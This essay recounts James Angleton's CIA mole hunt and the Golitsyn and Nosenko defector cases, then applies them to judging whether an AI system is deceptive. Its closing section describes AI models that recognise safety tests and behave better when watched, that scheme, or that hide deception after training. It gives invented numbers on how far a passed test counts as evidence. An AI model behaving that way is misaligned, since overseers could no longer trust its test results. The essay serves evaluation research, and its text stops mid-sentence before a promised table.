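# The "wilderness of mirrors": Angleton's mole hunt and the problem of judging whether an AI system is deceptive

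## What happened in Angleton's hunt for Soviet moles?

James Angleton was chief of counterintelligence at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1954 to 1974. Counterintelligence involves catching hostile spy services' agents and checking that one's own sources do not secretly work for those services. During the 1960s, Angleton came to believe that the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, had agents inside the CIA and controlled almost every Soviet citizen who offered the agency secrets. The hunt that followed confirmed one Soviet agent, who had already stopped working for the CIA, and damaged the careers of several loyal officers. People who test AI systems face a similar problem, because a system that behaves well in a test may be trustworthy or may only have noticed that it was being tested.

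A *mole*, or penetration, is a member of an intelligence service who secretly works for the opposing side. A *defector* is an officer who leaves one side's service and offers information to the other. Before relying on a defector, the receiving service tries to establish his *bona fides*, meaning that he is who he says he is and that the enemy does not control him. A *plant* (the CIA's usual word was "provocation") is a false defector or volunteer whom the enemy has sent to mislead. Angleton thought that the KGB sent plants to protect its moles, and that the moles reported back on whether the CIA believed the plants. Believers called this theory the "master plan" or "master plot". Critics called it the "Monster Plot", and John Hart, a veteran operations officer, used that name when he reviewed the affair in the CIA's *The Monster Plot* (1976).

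The phrase "wilderness of mirrors" comes from T. S. Eliot's poem "Gerontion". Angleton studied English at Yale, where he edited a poetry review that published Eliot, and Robarge (2009), in *The James Angleton Phenomenon*, counts the poem among Angleton's favourites. Royden (2011), in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, quotes a 1966 letter in which Angleton used the phrase, writing to the chief of counterintelligence in France's internal security service. Angleton wrote that the communist countries secretly agreed on their aims and then dealt with the West in different ways, "presenting a wilderness of mirrors to a confused West". He was describing deception by Moscow, but later writers applied the phrase to counterintelligence itself and to Angleton. When the journalist David Martin used it as a book title in 1980, Angleton publicly accused him of stealing it,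 though Cram (1993), in *Of Moles and Molehunters*, points out that Angleton had taken it from Eliot.

### Why suspicion was reasonable at first

Angleton learned his trade in London during the Second World War, in the counterintelligence branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime forerunner. The British were then running the Double Cross system. They had identified virtually all of Germany's agents in England, quietly arrested the ones they could not trust, and used the others to send false reports to Germany. British codebreakers could read German wireless traffic, so the British could check whether the Germans believed the reports. Angleton talked about Double Cross for the rest of his career. He concluded from it that large-scale deception was possible, and that the deceiver needed a way to see how the victim reacted.

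The Soviets had done something comparable. In the early 1920s the Cheka, the KGB's predecessor, took over a monarchist opposition group known as the Trust (or perhaps created it; this is still disputed) and presented it as serious resistance to the Bolsheviks. Most anti-Soviet Russians rallied to it, and several Western services secretly supported it. After a few years the Cheka arrested the leaders and broke the opposition. Between 1948 and 1952 communist Poland's security service, with KGB help, did the same with WiN, a resistance organisation with a real record against the Nazis. The United States and Britain backed WiN against the communist government, but WiN's two principal leaders had been working for the security service from the beginning.

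Angleton's first great mistake about a Soviet agent was to trust Kim Philby, a mole in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The two had known each other since the war, and Philby represented MI6 in Washington from 1949 to 1951. Records show that Philby visited the CIA 113 times in those years and met Angleton on 22 of those visits. Long lunches often followed. Philby came under suspicion in 1951, when his friend and lodger Guy Burgess defected to Moscow, and MI6 made Philby resign. A year later, according to Thomas Powers in the London Review of Books (2018), Angleton was still telling a friend that Philby would one day head MI6. Philby fled to Moscow in 1963.

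The KGB had made the opposite mistake and distrusted Philby. In 1943 a KGB analyst named Elena Modrzhinskaya decided that he was really working for the British, according to Royden's talk at a 2012 conference on Angleton (*Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*, Hoffman and Ostermann 2014). Her superiors accepted her conclusion and warned their London office against him, although he was one of the best sources they ever had.

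George Blake, also of MI6, was another Soviet agent. So was Heinz Felfe, who became deputy chief of counterintelligence against the Soviets in the West German service. Some CIA specialists believed that the Soviets had advanced Felfe's career by sacrificing productive operations for him to discover. Hart thought this theory had enough substance to explain why it impressed David Murphy and Tennent Bagley, who had both worked on Eastern Europe and would later run the CIA's handling of the defector Yuriy Nosenko. If the KGB would give away real spies to protect a better one, then accurate information from a source was weaker evidence that the source was genuine.

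Robarge, the CIA's chief historian, thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the CIA had moles too, given the Soviet record and the lack of evidence to the contrary. But Angleton was already more cautious than the evidence warranted. Michal Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer who defected to the CIA in January 1961, exposed Blake and Felfe and did the KGB a great deal of harm, yet Angleton never accepted him as a genuine defector.

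### Golitsyn and his growing claims

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected in Helsinki on 15 December 1961. He brought 23 KGB documents and asked for $10 million to fight the Soviet system. His one substantial lead about the CIA concerned an agent known as "Sasha", who had worked for the agency in Germany from at least 1953. Golitsyn thought Sasha's surname began with K and ended in "ski". Early in 1962 the CIA had a diagnosis of Golitsyn as a "paranoid personality". Hart found that the agency worried this would disrupt the interviews but did not see it as a reason to doubt what Golitsyn said.

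Accounts conflict on what Golitsyn first reported about other moles in the CIA. Royden, who drew on internal studies by senior CIA officers, writes that Golitsyn claimed no knowledge of any mole other than Sasha, and at one point "excluded the possibility" of a KGB agent placed as high as a country desk. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who re-examined the Nosenko affair in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), wrote that Golitsyn did report a high-level mole. The difference matters because in Heuer's account the hunt began from something Golitsyn had learned in the KGB, while in Royden's he arrived with no such knowledge and inferred the moles later, among people who already expected to find them. Royden's account has the advantage of drawing on Golitsyn's own words from the debriefings.

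His other claims certainly changed in that way. In August 1962 Golitsyn told the CIA that the split between the Soviet Union and China was real. One of his interviewers wondered aloud whether it might be a sophisticated deception, and soon Golitsyn was saying that it was. The following month he "went on strike" and refused further questioning until he could see the director of the CIA, John McCone, again. By December he was telling McCone that the split with Yugoslavia, Khrushchev's break with Stalinism and even the Cuban Missile Crisis were also deceptions.

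When Golitsyn returned from some months in Britain in 1963, Angleton's staff had full control of his case. He now said that the British politician Harold Wilson was a KGB agent and that Oleg Penkovskiy had been under KGB control. Penkovskiy was a Soviet colonel whose reports had helped Washington through the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviets had executed him that May. Angleton came to agree about Penkovskiy. In October 1964 Golitsyn named five CIA employees as moles and told McCone that "there could well be 30 penetrations".

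Golitsyn had been asking for the agency's files since 1962, and with Angleton's strong support he got them. Royden wrote in his article that Golitsyn accused the five and then received their personnel files, but said in his 2012 talk that Golitsyn made the accusations after reading files on the CIA's Soviet experts. Either way, Royden concludes, every accusation except the one about Sasha rested on Golitsyn's general knowledge of how the KGB worked and on his reading of the CIA's own papers.

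### Nosenko

Yuriy Nosenko worked against Americans in the branch of the KGB that dealt with foreign spies inside the Soviet Union. In June 1962, while in Geneva with a Soviet disarmament delegation, he offered the CIA information in return for about $250 in Swiss francs, which he needed to replace missing official money. One of his leads exposed a KGB spy in the British Admiralty, and a cable reported that he had "conclusively proved his bona fides". Angleton passed Nosenko's reports almost at once to Golitsyn, who suggested that the KGB had sent Nosenko to draw attention away from Golitsyn's own leads. Bagley, one of the two officers who had questioned Nosenko in Geneva, became the strongest advocate of this view. According to several accounts, Bagley believed in Nosenko until Angleton talked him out of it, but Bagley always denied that.

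Nosenko defected in January 1964, two months after the assassination of President Kennedy. He said he had been responsible for the KGB's handling of Lee Harvey Oswald, the president's assassin, when Oswald went to live in the Soviet Union in 1959. According to Nosenko, the KGB had never trusted or recruited Oswald and had nothing to do with the killing. Moscow would have wanted Washington to hear this, so it was sensible to be wary. Angleton and Golitsyn were also convinced that a mole in the CIA had betrayed an earlier Soviet source, Petr Popov. They argued that the same mole would have told the KGB about Nosenko's meetings in Geneva, and that the KGB would then never have let Nosenko travel again unless he was working for it. The argument is sound if the mole existed, but nobody had shown that it did.

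From April 1964 the CIA held Nosenko as a virtual prisoner. The examiner who gave him his first lie-detector test later said he had known beforehand that the test was supposed to show Nosenko was a plant and break his story. Interrogators told Nosenko that he had lied in every answer. Reviewers who reexamined the charts years later found no sign of deception on a number of the key questions. Nosenko had lied about his rank and some lesser things, but other supposed lies were the result of bad translation. From August 1965 to October 1967 he lived in near-total isolation.

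Responsibility for Nosenko's imprisonment is still disputed. Richard Helms, then in charge of the CIA's clandestine operations, said that he and McCone approved the isolation because so much depended on Nosenko's story about Oswald. Angleton blamed Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, for the hostile questioning, and said he would have let Nosenko talk and looked for inconsistencies. Robarge lists the common claim that Angleton ordered the imprisonment among those that nobody can fully prove. The CIA's Office of Security took over the case in October 1967 and ended the solitary confinement. Official reviews in 1968 judged Nosenko genuine, and the agency later employed him as a consultant, but Angleton kept calling him a plant.

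### HONETOL

In November 1964, Golitsyn's accusations led the CIA and the FBI to open a joint investigation code-named HONETOL, which combined the name of the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, with Golitsyn's first name, Anatoliy. Golitsyn wanted Hoover to take part in person, but Hoover declined. The FBI left the project in February 1965, and Angleton's side continued without it. By July the FBI had broken off all contact with Golitsyn.

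Sasha turned out to be Igor Orlov, who had worked for the CIA in Germany under the name Kopatskiy, apparently as a contract agent. Golitsyn settled the identification with further details in February 1964. By then Orlov no longer worked for the agency, so identifying him did not stop an active leak. The FBI agreed about Orlov but dismissed the rest of Golitsyn's cases.

The search for Sasha had already harmed an innocent CIA officer, Peter Karlow, who had served in Germany. Golitsyn had picked out Karlow's birth name, "Klibanski", from a list of CIA employees with Slavic names. The FBI investigated him fully and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha, but the CIA still pressed him to resign, reportedly at Angleton's urging. Golitsyn's search of the operational files also brought suspicion on Richard Kovich, an officer in the Soviet division. The FBI found no basis even for opening an investigation,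 but Kovich's career advanced no further. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and the family of Kovich.

Murphy's case is the strangest, because he had come to believe the theory himself. In 1967 his division produced a 125-page study of Soviet provocation, which concluded that such operations always involved a mole in the target service. Golitsyn suspected him anyway, apparently partly because Murphy had refused him certain files. The FBI saw no reason to investigate, and in 1970 Angleton's own staff reviewed Murphy's record and cleared him, but Angleton remained suspicious. Reviewers pulled the files of "scores" of other officers, and the hunt reached allied services as well. In Canada, the Mounties' security service dismissed Leslie James Bennett in 1972 after taking Golitsyn's advice on the case. Cram records that the service had no substantial evidence against Bennett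 and that he had passed his lie-detector tests.

Bagley defended these inquiries at the 2012 conference. He said that each had followed a specific lead, that ignoring a lead would have been negligent, and that outsiders do not know what most of the leads were. Much of the record is still secret, but Royden had read the internal studies and found nothing behind the accusations except Golitsyn's inferences. The FBI, which had good reason to want to find a real spy, looked into the same people and dropped the matter.

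### What the hunt did to operations

Hart's CIA study contains the most detailed account of the damage, though he acknowledged that he had been able to measure little of it. Searching the many case files affected by the theory would have taken too long, so he chose a few cases as illustrations. One concerned two Soviet diplomats, Vladimir Suslov in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev in Paris, whom Nosenko had recommended for recruitment. The CIA had independent reports that both men might be open to an approach, but Bagley took those reports as a sign that the KGB was dangling them as bait. The division made some efforts to follow up, but Hart could not establish how serious they were. He wrote in the study that "nobody knows" how many more agents and defectors the CIA might have won by encouraging the people who came to it.

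The damage may still have been large. Hart found that almost every human source who gave the CIA strategic intelligence on the Soviet Union and its allies between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered, so presuming that volunteers were plants meant suspecting nearly all of them. The agency's inspector general reported in 1968 that the Soviet division had "gained a reputation for excessive pessimism", and William Colby, who became director in the 1970s, told his son that under Angleton the CIA had been "frozen solid".

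Bagley called the talk of paralysis "pure invention" and said the agency had turned away no defectors in Angleton's time. Burton Gerber, who ran operations in Eastern Europe in those years, told the same conference that work against the Soviet Union did stall, because any case that touched on Nosenko or the master plot fell under suspicion. But he said nobody seriously questioned the East European sources, and they produced "some fantastic intelligence". Gerber was describing his own cases and had no stake in defending Angleton, so his narrower account of the damage is probably the one to accept.

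The freeze had begun to lift before Angleton left. Helms, by then director, sent Murphy to Paris as chief of station and in 1971 put David Blee, an outsider with no deep background in counterintelligence, in charge of the Soviet division. Over three or four afternoons, Angleton briefed Blee for three or four hours at a time, going through decades of Soviet cases without notes. He ended by asking whether Blee now saw the pattern. Blee told a colleague that he did not. He put the theory aside and had the division start recruiting Russians.

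Angleton, meanwhile, went to Paris and told the head of French foreign intelligence that Murphy was a Soviet agent. Colby ordered one more review of Murphy's file, which again produced nothing, and Royden calls this the final straw. On 22 December 1974, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had been running operations, some of them connected with Angleton's staff, against dissidents inside the United States. Colby forced Angleton out within days.

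### A disputed legacy

Bagley never gave up the case against Nosenko. He restated it in a 2007 book, *Spy Wars*, and in 2012 he said a former KGB general had told him about being invited to help run Nosenko as a KGB operation. Royden replied that former KGB officers in Moscow had not been honest about their work against the Americans, especially when talking to a known supporter of Angleton's thesis. Royden also thought fifty years of evidence strongly suggested that Nosenko was genuine.

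Angleton was partly right to suspect that the CIA had moles. Cram lists two during Angleton's time, and Angleton's staff caught neither. One was Karl Koecher, who worked for Czech intelligence, which shared his material with the KGB. The other was a long-term Chinese agent. Robarge blames such failures on a fixation with the Soviets that led the staff to largely ignore the Czech, Chinese, East German and Cuban services.

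Angleton's defenders have a more serious complaint about what came afterwards. Bagley said the new leadership was so determined not to repeat the mole hunt that it gave sources the benefit of the doubt and sneered at suspicion as "sick-think". He cited the CIA's agents in Cuba, all of whom turned out to be under Cuban control. His main example was the Soviets' arrest of the CIA's sources inside their intelligence services in the mid-1980s. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had been selling the agency's secrets to the KGB, and was not exposed until 1994. Charles Battaglia, who had worked for the Senate intelligence committee, agreed that counterintelligence had seemed less effective after Angleton left, citing Ames.

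Royden answered that no service can stop an individual from deciding to sell secrets, and that the way to learn of such people is to recruit spies on the other side. That explains why Ames could start spying better than it explains why the CIA took so long to find him. A reluctance to suspect colleagues is plausibly part of the reason for the delay, though Bagley and Battaglia offered little beyond their impressions of the agency's mood. The KGB also contributed to the delay. Royden said that while Ames was in place, it ran a couple of small disinformation operations to persuade the CIA that something other than a mole had caused the loss of its agents.

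## Why could no evidence clear a suspected source, and what eventually did?

Nothing Nosenko said or did could clear him, because the officers who suspected him interpreted every outcome as deception. They took good information as something the KGB had given up to make him credible, and bad information as part of a false story. Other officers cleared him after taking over the case in 1967. They asked whether a genuine defector might have behaved as he did, and they followed up his leads and found that these had seriously harmed the KGB.

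### How the suspicion supported itself

Heuer (1987), in *Nosenko*, reconstructs the argument from the CIA's files and from his own memory of the 1960s, when he believed it himself. It began with the beliefs, reasonable at the time, that the KGB probably had a mole in the CIA and that it had become serious about disinformation, for which it had set up a special department in 1959. Goleniewski had reported that in extreme cases the KGB would sacrifice some of its agents to raise the standing of a mole. Golitsyn, who thought his own information was very damaging, then predicted that the KGB would have to send someone to discredit it.

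Nosenko contacted the CIA six months after Golitsyn defected. He described about ten KGB operations that Golitsyn had already reported, although the two men had worked in different parts of the KGB. He also explained how the Soviets had in 1959 caught Petr Popov, the CIA's agent in Soviet military intelligence (the GRU). According to Nosenko, a maid had treated an American embassy officer's clothes with a powder that set off a sensor in the Soviet postal system, and the KGB had then picked up three letters that the officer had mailed for the CIA.

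If that was true, Popov's arrest was no reason to think the CIA had a mole. But officers who already believed in the mole took the story as proof of one. They reasoned that the mole had betrayed Popov and that the KGB had sent Nosenko to supply a harmless explanation for the arrest. They then argued in a circle, using their conclusion that Nosenko was a plant as further evidence for the mole, since the KGB would hardly run such a risky operation with nothing important to protect.

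Bagley called this kind of analysis "mirror reading". Hart's team at the CIA never found a definition of the term in the thousands of pages that Bagley and his staff left behind. In practice, it meant treating a suspect's statements as clues to what the enemy wanted the CIA to believe. When Nosenko said that surveillance had caught Popov, a mirror reader would conclude that the KGB wanted the CIA to believe this and that a mole had really betrayed him. This reasoning works only if the analyst already knows that the enemy controls the speaker. If Nosenko was genuine, his statement was ordinary evidence that surveillance had caught Popov.

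Nosenko's critics treated the rest of the evidence in a similar way. When he described an operation that another defector had reported, they gave him no credit, because the KGB already knew that operation had been exposed. When he described a new operation, they doubted the information because nobody could confirm it. They took mistakes and gaps in his life story as proof that it was false. When he admitted lying about his rank and career, his interrogators decided that he was covering up the holes they had found. One officer suspected him because he announced his defection without emotion, as if he had rehearsed it. When he later became upset at his interrogators' accusations, they held that against him too.

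Other sources could not clear Nosenko. Royden explains that the believers treated any Soviet volunteer who vouched for him as another provocation by definition. They also presumed that a source who knew about Soviet intelligence but reported neither the mole nor the great deception was part of the deception. Intelligence officers normally check a source against independent ones, but Hart pointed out that the theory left the CIA with none.

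### What the probabilities allow

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Here it is the probability of the evidence if the source is a plant, divided by its probability if he is genuine. A ratio above 1 favours the view that he is a plant, a ratio below 1 favours the view that he is genuine, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the question.

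Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of volunteers are plants, and that 80% of genuine volunteers but only 10% of plants provide valuable leads. Out of 1,000 volunteers, 720 of the 900 genuine ones and 10 of the 100 plants provide valuable leads. Learning that a man's leads are valuable therefore cuts the chance that he is a plant from 10% to 10 in 730, or about 1.4%. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.8, or one eighth.

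If the KGB gives its plants leads as good as a genuine volunteer's, 80 of the 100 plants provide valuable leads, along with the same 720 genuine volunteers. The chance that a source with valuable leads is a plant then stays at 10%. This view is consistent, but anyone who holds it has to accept that valuable leads are no evidence for his theory either, and that his suspicion rests entirely on whatever made him choose 10% at the start.

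The believers went further and counted both good leads and bad ones against Nosenko, which violates the rules of probability. The chance that a volunteer is a plant before the evidence comes in must equal the average of the chances after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the first version of the example, 73% of volunteers provide valuable leads, which lowers the chance to 1.4%. The other 27% do not, which raises it to 33%. The weighted average is 10%, the same as the starting chance. A believer who thinks plants provide *better* leads than genuine volunteers must therefore become less suspicious of a man whose leads are poor.

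| Share of plants that provide valuable leads (illustrative) | Chance of a plant after valuable leads | Chance of a plant after no valuable leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 11% | 5% |

The right row depends on how much the KGB was willing to give away. The CIA could reasonably argue about that, but it needed evidence from other cases to settle it. An analyst who picks the row after seeing the leads can reach any verdict he likes.

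Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, used Nosenko to illustrate how the hypothesis of deception, once an analyst assumes it, is "almost immune to disconfirmation", because he can make nearly any evidence fit. But Heuer also reported that people often miss real deception. The historian Barton Whaley had studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, and deception had worked in 91% of the cases where someone tried it. In ten cases, detailed plans of attack had reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes. Ten cases are too few to give reliable rates, but they suggest that more suspicion would not have been enough. Heuer thought a more suspicious analyst would mostly reject information that did not fit his existing beliefs, which might be the true information.

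### Heuer's five criteria

In his later article Heuer sorted the arguments about Nosenko into five ways of judging whether a source is deceptive.

An analyst who starts from *motive* asks, like a prosecutor, whether the enemy had a reason to deceive, the opportunity and the means. The master plot came from this reasoning. It can alert a service to a deception that a well-prepared plant would never reveal, and Heuer thought the CIA would have been irresponsible to ignore the possibility. But it shows only what could have happened. Many people with a motive and an opportunity to cheat on their taxes don't. The analyst also needs to know whether the enemy regularly runs such operations. The best precedent was Felfe, whose career in West German intelligence the KGB had advanced with double agents. Those agents had little access to secrets, so the KGB had given up little to help him. Heuer found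 no evidence that it had supported Philby or Blake in this way.

Most counterintelligence officers look for *anomalies and inconsistencies*, and Bagley built his formal case on them. This method is attractive because it tests claims the source has actually made. But the analyst has to know what is normal in the enemy's service, and the CIA knew very little about Nosenko's part of the KGB. Nosenko said he had been deputy chief of a section, so his interrogators expected him to know everything an American deputy would know. In 1968 someone checked the Russian word he had used, *zamestitel*, and found that "assistant" was probably a better translation. In 1962 he had described a man who repaired code machines, and the CIA thought he meant a garage mechanic. When he corrected this in 1964, his questioners accused him of changing his story.

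Nosenko's strange career made more sense once the CIA understood that he was the spoiled son of a Soviet minister and that his parents' connections had kept him in the KGB. He had lied about when he joined, giving three different dates in all, to hide that he had failed an examination in Marxism-Leninism and graduated a year late. Heuer points out that if the KGB had invented his career, it would surely have made him learn such an important date. But some anomalies remain. Nosenko said that the KGB had never questioned Oswald, a former Marine radar operator, before letting him stay in the Soviet Union. Hart defended Nosenko before Congress in 1978 but called his account of Oswald "incredible".

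A *litmus test* compares a doubtful source with something the analyst already knows. If he is certain of it, he can draw strong conclusions. The CIA used its belief that Nosenko was a plant as the standard, and about a dozen other sources failed. One was Aleksandr Cherepanov, a former KGB officer who gave secret KGB papers to an American couple in Moscow in late 1963. The papers supported Nosenko's account of Popov's arrest. The US embassy suspected a provocation and returned the papers after the CIA had copied them. The KGB worked out who had supplied them. Nosenko later said that he had joined the search for Cherepanov and that the KGB had executed Cherepanov.

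Yuriy Loginov, a KGB officer trained to live abroad under a false identity, was already working for the CIA. He reported seeing the KGB search Cherepanov's country house, which was next door to his father's. The CIA decided Loginov was a plant as well and arranged for South Africa to arrest him. He spent six months in solitary confinement, and two CIA officers then questioned him for more than three months, but he did not change his story. In July 1969 he was part of a prisoner exchange that the CIA had encouraged, and he resisted for four hours before his guards forced him over to the KGB. Heuer thought both men had been genuine and that the Soviets might have executed Loginov. In the conference record edited by Hoffman and Ostermann, Bagley says others have badly misreported Loginov's case but does not say how.

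*Cost accounting* means judging whether a deception would lose the enemy more than it could gain. Nosenko's defenders relied on this method. Nosenko had identified, or given leads to, 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners in whom the KGB had taken an interest. Golitsyn had said only that the Moscow embassy was bugged, but Nosenko said which offices to search and where in them to look. When the Americans tore out the walls, they found 52 microphones, 47 of them still working. A large loss to the enemy is good evidence against deception, but a small loss proves little, because a genuine source may not know much. The method is also least reliable when the stakes are highest, since an enemy might sacrifice almost anything for a large enough gain.

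Both sides had agreed to judge Nosenko separately from the other suspected plants, so nobody added up how much the KGB would have given away through all of them. Heuer thought the total would have been a very powerful argument against the theory. A former head of counterintelligence in the Soviet division began to doubt the theory when he learned that an East European officer had been supplying important Warsaw Pact military documents for years. The most committed believers decided instead that the mole must be even more senior. At various times, some of those involved suspected the director of the CIA and even Angleton.

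In a *predictive test*, the analyst states in advance what he expects to see if the source is a plant, which makes a failed prediction harder to explain away. The test works only if new results keep arriving and the analyst is willing to find out that he is wrong. Nobody formally tested the theory this way, but its supporters expected that Nosenko would break under interrogation, that investigators would find the mole, and that Nosenko's leads would point to agents the KGB could spare. Nosenko confessed only to self-serving lies, and the investigators found no mole of the kind they expected. Some of the leads were worthless, but a significant number exposed valuable agents. Of these results, the exposed agents count most against the theory. A well-trained plant might also have refused to confess, but the KGB would have had little reason to let him expose its best agents.

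The same reasoning makes Golitsyn's prediction less impressive. Someone like Nosenko did appear, but another KGB officer might well have approached the CIA anyway. The more specific part of the prediction, that the newcomer would discredit Golitsyn, was wrong. Nosenko never said a bad word about him. In three of the most important cases both men had reported, Nosenko's more detailed information allowed Western services to stop the KGB's operations.

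### The reviews

In August 1966 Helms gave the Soviet division 60 days to finish its case against Nosenko. Bagley delivered an 835-page report in February 1967 that listed hundreds of gaps and discrepancies. He concluded that Nosenko had probably never been a KGB officer, although Golitsyn had confirmed knowing him as one. Gordon Stewart, a senior officer who reviewed the case for the CIA's deputy director, thought the report read like a prosecutor's brief. He agreed that Nosenko had said many false things but thought that personal motives, faulty memory and coincidence could explain them. The division cut the report to 407 pages, using comments from Angleton's staff. By the time it finished, in February 1968, the Office of Security had taken over the case.

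Bruce Solie, of that office, spent nine months interviewing Nosenko again, this time on friendly terms. He wanted to learn as much as possible about the KGB and to let Nosenko give one coherent account of himself. When something did not fit, Solie looked for an innocent explanation and accepted that he might not always find one. The FBI reported at least nine new counterintelligence cases as a result of the interviews. In October 1968 Solie concluded that Nosenko was genuine. Helms gave him a medal for the work, about four years after giving Bagley one for unmasking Nosenko as a plant.

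Solie's approach was also biased, since a clever plant would have benefited from such a sympathetic interviewer. In the CIA's obituary *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, Heuer's former colleague James Bruce recalls that Heuer came to see Bagley and Solie as opposing lawyers, each picking the evidence that suited him. This led Heuer to develop Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method in which the analyst compares each piece of evidence with every hypothesis and gives the most weight to evidence that fits some hypotheses but not others.

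Three experienced officers from the Soviet division carried out the fairest of the early reviews. They started with different views and agreed that if any of them thought an anomaly was important, the other two had to address it. They easily agreed that most of the inconsistencies Bagley had raised were insignificant, which left 14. In January 1969 they split two to one in Nosenko's favour. One of the two in the majority had at first believed that the KGB had sent Nosenko. The dissenter had been one of the main advocates of the master plot theory, but he was now much less sure of it.

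Heuer believed that an analyst's choice of criterion largely determines his verdict. The three officers fit this view poorly, because they used the same written criteria as Bagley and reached the opposite verdict. But they had better evidence, because the CIA was by then translating an accurate transcript of the 1962 meetings. They also had to answer one another's arguments, while Bagley had set out to prove a case.

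Hart's team of five spent about six months on the affair in 1976 and concluded that Nosenko had been genuine from the beginning. Heuer thought that Hart had not really answered the case against Nosenko. Hart saw no need to rebut the arguments of Bagley's side in detail because he thought its treatment of Nosenko had discredited it, but the CIA could have mistreated a real plant too. In 1981 Bagley asked the new director, William Casey, to reopen the case. Casey assigned it to Jack Fieldhouse, who answered Bagley point by point and again found in Nosenko's favour.

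### Bagley's reply and the later evidence

Bagley's best argument was that Nosenko's leads had little value because they concerned operations the KGB had already lost, agents who no longer had access to secrets, or people nobody could identify. Investigators could check this argument, unlike the claim that a plant might give away anything. He was right about some of the leads, but the microphones and the agents investigators caught were real losses to the KGB.

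Bagley had also found hundreds of anomalies, but counting them one by one made the case against Nosenko look stronger than it was. An innocent man may contradict himself once or twice, so hundreds of problems would be powerful evidence if each had arisen separately. But many of them came from the same few causes, such as a bad transcript, an unusual career and Nosenko's habit of exaggerating.

At the 2012 conference, Bagley said that Angleton's critics had called his scepticism paranoia. He said that at least two moles besides Karl Koecher had worked in the CIA in Angleton's time, and that circumstantial evidence pointed to two more. One of them, whom the KGB called "Dobble", had exposed twelve people who were secretly helping the CIA. If that is right, Heuer was too confident that the KGB had no source in the CIA who could do such damage. But the KGB could have had a mole and still lost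 a genuine defector. To show that the KGB had sent Nosenko back to Geneva, Bagley needed a mole who knew about the 1962 meetings, and he did not identify one.

When Hart visited Bagley in 1976, Bagley asked whether any new evidence had confirmed Nosenko's story, and Hart said no. Heuer thought he should have said yes. Later KGB defectors and agents had reported that Nosenko's defection caused real distress in the KGB, and that the KGB would not want to use one of its own officers as a false defector. None of them had heard of the great deception Bagley suspected. Bagley argued that a highly secret group, separate from the KGB's known directorates, ran it. Heuer replied that more people in the KGB had known about Philby, Blake and Felfe than one might expect. For Bagley's theory to be true, almost the entire KGB would have to be a cover organisation, without most of its officers knowing.

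The case of Dmitriy Polyakov, a GRU colonel whom the FBI recruited in New York in January 1962, is even harder to reconcile with the theory. He later worked for the CIA in Burma and India, and Royden counts him among the most productive Soviet sources the agency ever had. Angleton always maintained, wrongly, that the KGB controlled him. The Soviets arrested Polyakov in about 1985, after two of their moles, Aldrich Ames and the FBI's Robert Hanssen, had confirmed that he was a spy. They later executed him. They would have had little reason to kill a plant after more than twenty years of service, so the execution is strong evidence that he was genuine. It might not have persuaded Angleton, who came to believe that Penkovskiy was a plant even though the Soviets had executed him too.

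## What does good behaviour in a test show about an AI system?

Passing a test shows that an AI system can behave well under the conditions of that test. Whether it shows more depends on how often the system can tell a test from ordinary use, and on how it behaves when it cannot. The most capable models of late 2026 recognise many tests, and experiments on earlier models suggest that models behave better when they do, so a pass is often weak evidence of honesty. Testers usually learn more from a failure, although some of the best-known failures came from experiments that pushed the model towards bad behaviour.

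### What counts as deception

A *deceptive AI system* causes false beliefs in its overseers in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot that gets a date wrong is only mistaken. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) adds that a deceptive system must represent the facts accurately while giving out false information. This is hard to establish, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

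Researchers use the word *scheming* for the more serious case, in which a system covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. According to Meinke (2025), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, the system would need a goal it can pursue coherently, and would have to understand that its developers did not intend the goal and are watching. Meinke works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

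A deceptive system has a reason to pass safety tests, because developers retrain or hold back models that fail. An honest system passes because it behaves the same way everywhere. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a deceptive system to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks so well that he looks law-abiding. If developers penalise deception during training and it seems to disappear, the model may have stopped deceiving or may have learned to hide it, and both look the same from outside.

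Several writers have compared AI systems with spies, but mostly using cases other than Angleton's. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, uses Ames, Hanssen and Philby, who all had legitimate access and could influence what their own services saw. In each case the service trusted someone too much. Graves wants intelligence agencies to keep re-vetting the AI models they use, as they do their officers. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* gives government agencies similar advice. Cummings (2024), in *People, ideas, machines VIII*, draws lessons from Angleton for readers concerned with AI, but they are mostly about espionage, such as how easily foreign spies could steal from AI companies.

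*Paranoia* (2025) comes closer to Angleton's problem, though it does not mention him. The essay describes people whose adversaries try to corrupt every method of checking, including the inspectors. Such people tend to ignore their sources, purge anyone they distrust, or make themselves unpredictable. The essay considers these responses often reasonable, but with serious drawbacks. The CIA tried the first two in the 1960s, when it discounted Soviet volunteers and sidelined its own officers.

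### What a pass is worth

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest model passes a safety test 95% of the time. A deceptive model passes just as often when it recognises the test, but only 30% of the time when it does not.

If the deceptive model recognises 20% of tests, it passes 43% of all tests, and an honest model is about 2.2 times as likely to pass. If the deceptive model recognises 90% of tests, it passes 88.5% of all tests, and an honest model is only about 1.07 times as likely to pass.

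Failures hold up better. The honest model fails 5% of the time. The deceptive one fails 57% of the time if it recognises a fifth of the tests, and 11.5% of the time if it recognises nine tenths, so even then a failure is more than twice as likely to come from the deceptive model. For a tester who starts with a 10% suspicion, the results look like this:

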